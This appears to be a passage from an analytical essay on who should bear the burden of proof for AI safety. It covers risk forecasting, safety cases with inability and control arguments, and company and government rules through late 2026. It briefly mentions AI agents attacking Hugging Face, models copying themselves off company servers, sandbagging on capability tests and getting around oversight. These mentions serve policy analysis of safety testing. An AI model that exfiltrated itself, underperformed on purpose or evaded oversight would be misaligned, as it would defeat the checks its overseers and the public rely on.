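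That is a strong argument against forbidding a small company to publish its software because of someone's guess, for example. It is weaker when the company's own project might endanger everyone. People living near a planned chemical plant can reasonably reject the owner's belief that it is safe, and they didn't agree to take the risk. Most countries make drug companies show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and few people consider this an illegitimate limit on freedom.

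In *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman mainly argues that people can't avoid estimating risk, because everyone who takes a position on policy has an estimate in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor call for policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", a word that readers will interpret very differently. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. Another reader of their essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident of that claim either. This seems right, because their doubts about forecasting apply equally to their own forecast about restrictions.

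Hickman's example of a successful forecast is less convincing. On Metaculus, the forecasting site where she worked, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still saying it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. But wars have happened many times and this question had an answer within weeks, so the forecast's success doesn't show that anyone can forecast extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for international politics.

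How much the unreliability matters depends on the price of the policy. In the first example, with a cost of 1 and a threshold of 0.2%, the median expert and the median superforecaster would both support the restriction. If it cost 20, with a threshold of 4%, neither would. They would disagree if it cost 5, because the threshold would then be 1%. So better estimates would be most useful for policies of middling cost, and governments can often decide about very cheap or very expensive ones without them. (The loss of 1,000 is invented, and the tournament figures cover only extinction.)

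Narayanan and Kapoor are also right to warn about infinite stakes. They compare some arguments about AI to Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. If the loss in the example were a billion instead of 1,000, the restriction would be worthwhile at a probability of one in 500 million, and nobody can tell a risk that small from one ten times smaller. Someone who counts every person who might ever be born can easily arrive at a loss that large. The rule is much more useful for a catastrophe of a definite size, such as ten million deaths.

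They recommend policies that do some good across a wide range of risk estimates. The reader who criticised their claim about restrictions agrees, but suggests that the policies should also do enough good if the risk turns out to be high. A policy that would be nice to have if the risk were 0.01% but hopeless if it were 10% doesn't really suit both estimates.

### What is a safety case?

A government can ask the developer to explain why a system is safe enough, instead of asking outsiders to estimate the danger. The explanation usually takes the form of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Regulators of dangerous industries used safety cases long before AI. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), "safe enough" means that the system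 doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, so the developer doesn't have to prove that an accident is impossible.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could argue that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer first describes the system and where it will run, then lists the outcomes it must avoid, such as the system copying itself off the company's computers. The developer then states any assumptions, for example that nobody can steal the model. Next, the developer divides the whole system into smaller parts and shows that no part is likely to cause one of those outcomes alone. Finally, the developer looks for ways the parts could cause one together.

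The last step is easy to neglect. In July 2026, OpenAI expected its agents to work alone, so a safety case that covered one agent at a time would have missed how they attacked Hugging Face.

Clymer and colleagues suggest keeping the estimated probability of a catastrophe while a system is in use below some limit, such as 0.1%. Their definition of "catastrophe" starts at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage, a much lower threshold than Sotala's, and they want lower limits for worse outcomes. But a limit for each system doesn't cap the total risk from many releases, because small risks add up.

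A company that writes its own safety case has reason to leave out bad news. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case, but in 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer who led the inquiry proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that people would look for what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues would keep both. Outside experts would write a risk case against the system and debate it with the developer, and an evaluator would then decide, in a process similar to a trial.

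### Who has the burden when a model is weak?

The simplest kind of safety case rests on an inability argument, the claim that the system is too weak to cause the harm, whatever its aims. In the method Clymer and colleagues describe, a "red team", whose members think like attackers, lists the ways the system or its users could cause a disaster if nobody restrained them. The team then designs safe substitute tasks that any system capable of the harmful ones could also do. To test whether an AI could support itself online, for instance, testers could ask it to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs. If the AI fails even after the developer trains it on demonstrations, the testers infer that it couldn't carry out the larger plan.

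Showing that a system has an ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. A single success proves the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers prompted the system badly or that it performed poorly on purpose. The testers may also miss a method that a criminal will find, or the system may become more capable after its release, when users connect it to new software.

Repeating the test provides only limited assurance. If a system fails 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, since a system with that rate would fail all 100 about 5% of the time. A rate that high matters if many copies can try. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a margin of safety, which developers can measure by testing easier versions of the dangerous task. A system that can't do even the easy versions is probably far from being able to do the real task. In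 their 2024 illustration, the most difficult task was an autonomous cyberattack on a real target, an attack of the kind OpenAI's agents carried out two years later.

The dispute about capability matters most here because it determines who has to prove what. While an inability argument holds, the developer doesn't have to prove anything about a system's aims, since a system that can't do the harm is no threat even if its aims are terrible. If the argument fails, the developer has to give another reason to think the system is safe. Clymer and colleagues compare this to arguing that a diamond is safe from a robber. Someone who can't say that the robber is too weak to steal it can still argue that he is in jail (control), that he doesn't steal (trustworthiness) or that a reliable head of security vouches for the diamond's safety (deference).

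Control arguments assume the worst about a system's aims, so a developer with good enough restraints could proceed without proving anything about those aims. But restraints get less reliable as systems become more capable, and a developer who can't show that the restraints would hold needs evidence about what the system would do without them.

Someone who believes that only superintelligence could cause a catastrophe is in effect making an inability argument for every weaker system. If that belief is true, developers should find it easy to show that each model can't do the harm, so the sceptic has little reason to oppose a rule requiring developers to try, apart from the cost of the tests. But Clymer and colleagues expect inability arguments to fail long before superintelligence. They think that AI able to do half of the intellectual work in a large economy, measured by its value, could probably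 also earn money and copy itself across the internet.

An inability argument can hold for some harms and not others. After the summer of 2026, nobody could reasonably claim that the best models can't break into a company. But a developer might still show that the same models can't cause a pandemic or keep running after their owners try to shut them down, and for those harms it wouldn't have to prove anything about the models' aims.

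### What did developers have to show by December 2026?

Anthropic once had such a rule. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes its promise to make an "affirmative case" about the risks from "models pursuing misaligned goals". The duty applied only once a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around regular risk reports. Semafor reported at the time that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

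The change makes commercial sense, because a company that pauses alone may lose its customers and reduce the total risk very little. But it also means that a company that fails to show its work is safe no longer has to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping.

In September, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by reward) on their most advanced models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines don't cover how staff or customers use a model after training.

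The guidelines include something like a risk case. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague has to write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in each safety case, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can stop the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. These requirements place a real burden on the people who want to train the model, although everyone with a veto works for the company that would profit from it.

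OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to each new stage, from research to internal use to public release. OpenAI had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it lacked time to meet its own standards, so the rules had some effect. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI asked the whole industry to accept a similar burden, with developers showing they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. OpenAI was more cautious about giving governments a veto. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the international standards OpenAI proposed in September would not automatically create licences or require approval before release.

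Amodei asked for more on the same day. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists his proposals for American law, which include risk assessments before companies train advanced models, and independent tests with government power to block models that fail. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that Anthropic itself planned to try a wait of only 14 days, and that companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules.

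None of this was law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation had largely stalled, though the Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary. According to InfoCom, Amodei welcomed it but argued that one company breaking its promises would be enough to put the public at risk. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing their most advanced models that autumn, saying they meant to pace the work rather than stop it.

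American states have done more than the federal government. California makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois has an audit law. Publication lets outsiders criticise a plan, and an audit can reveal whether the company followed it. But neither requires a company to show that its system is safe before going ahead.

The European Union comes closer to such a rule. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and companies that sign its code of practice promise to go ahead only if they judge those risks acceptable. But within limits, the companies set their own criteria for what is acceptable, so they partly decide how much they have to justify. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit the European and Californian rules. The framework covers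 released models and, in some cases, models used only by OpenAI's staff, where the danger is that a model might get around oversight.

### Should superintelligence wait for proof of safety?

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 puts the heaviest burden on developers, since its prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe to build and the public strongly supported building it. In the United States, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible can still support such a ban, since banning something impossible would do little harm as long as the ban didn't also stop useful work.

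Critics deny that it would cost so little. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said on a podcast in January 2026 that constant talk of the end of the world scares people away from investments that would make AI safer. Nvidia earns more when people invest in AI, but he could still be right that investment improves safety. Hugging Face, for example, used AI to detect and analyse the attack on its systems. If a ban slowed work on defences more than it slowed dangerous systems, $f$ in the rule could be negative, and then no probability of catastrophe would justify the ban. This objection is stronger against a broad halt than against a ban on superintelligence, which would let companies keep improving less capable systems. But companies would still need to know where the limit was, and there is no agreed test for superintelligence.

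According to InfoCom, President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and has argued for milder ones because China might catch up. This objection is strongest against a ban by one country. Suppose a ban costs 20 and the loss from a catastrophe is still 1,000. If the United States and China both kept to the ban and it removed half the risk, it would be worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe were above 4%. If only the United States stopped and this removed a twentieth of the risk, the probability would have to be above 40%, even before counting the harm from losing the lead.

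But the argument about China assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first will control it. If the builder loses control, it matters much less which country built it, and both governments have a reason to agree on limits. Amodei wants to keep the American lead through stricter export controls and use that lead to develop AI more carefully. This would give companies some time without requiring China's agreement.

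Developers of a superintelligence may also be unable to meet the standard of proof. They could not argue that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, because it would be designed to surpass people in nearly everything. They would have to rely on control measures, evidence about the system's aims or assessments by other AI systems. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues rated 16 arguments that could form part of a safety case, and none got full marks for being usable soon, convincing and applicable to very powerful AI. If that is still true, a ban that required such proof would last until researchers found better arguments, which might take a few years or never happen. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could think this well worth the wait, but someone who puts it at one in a million would see the ban as giving up large benefits for almost no added safety.
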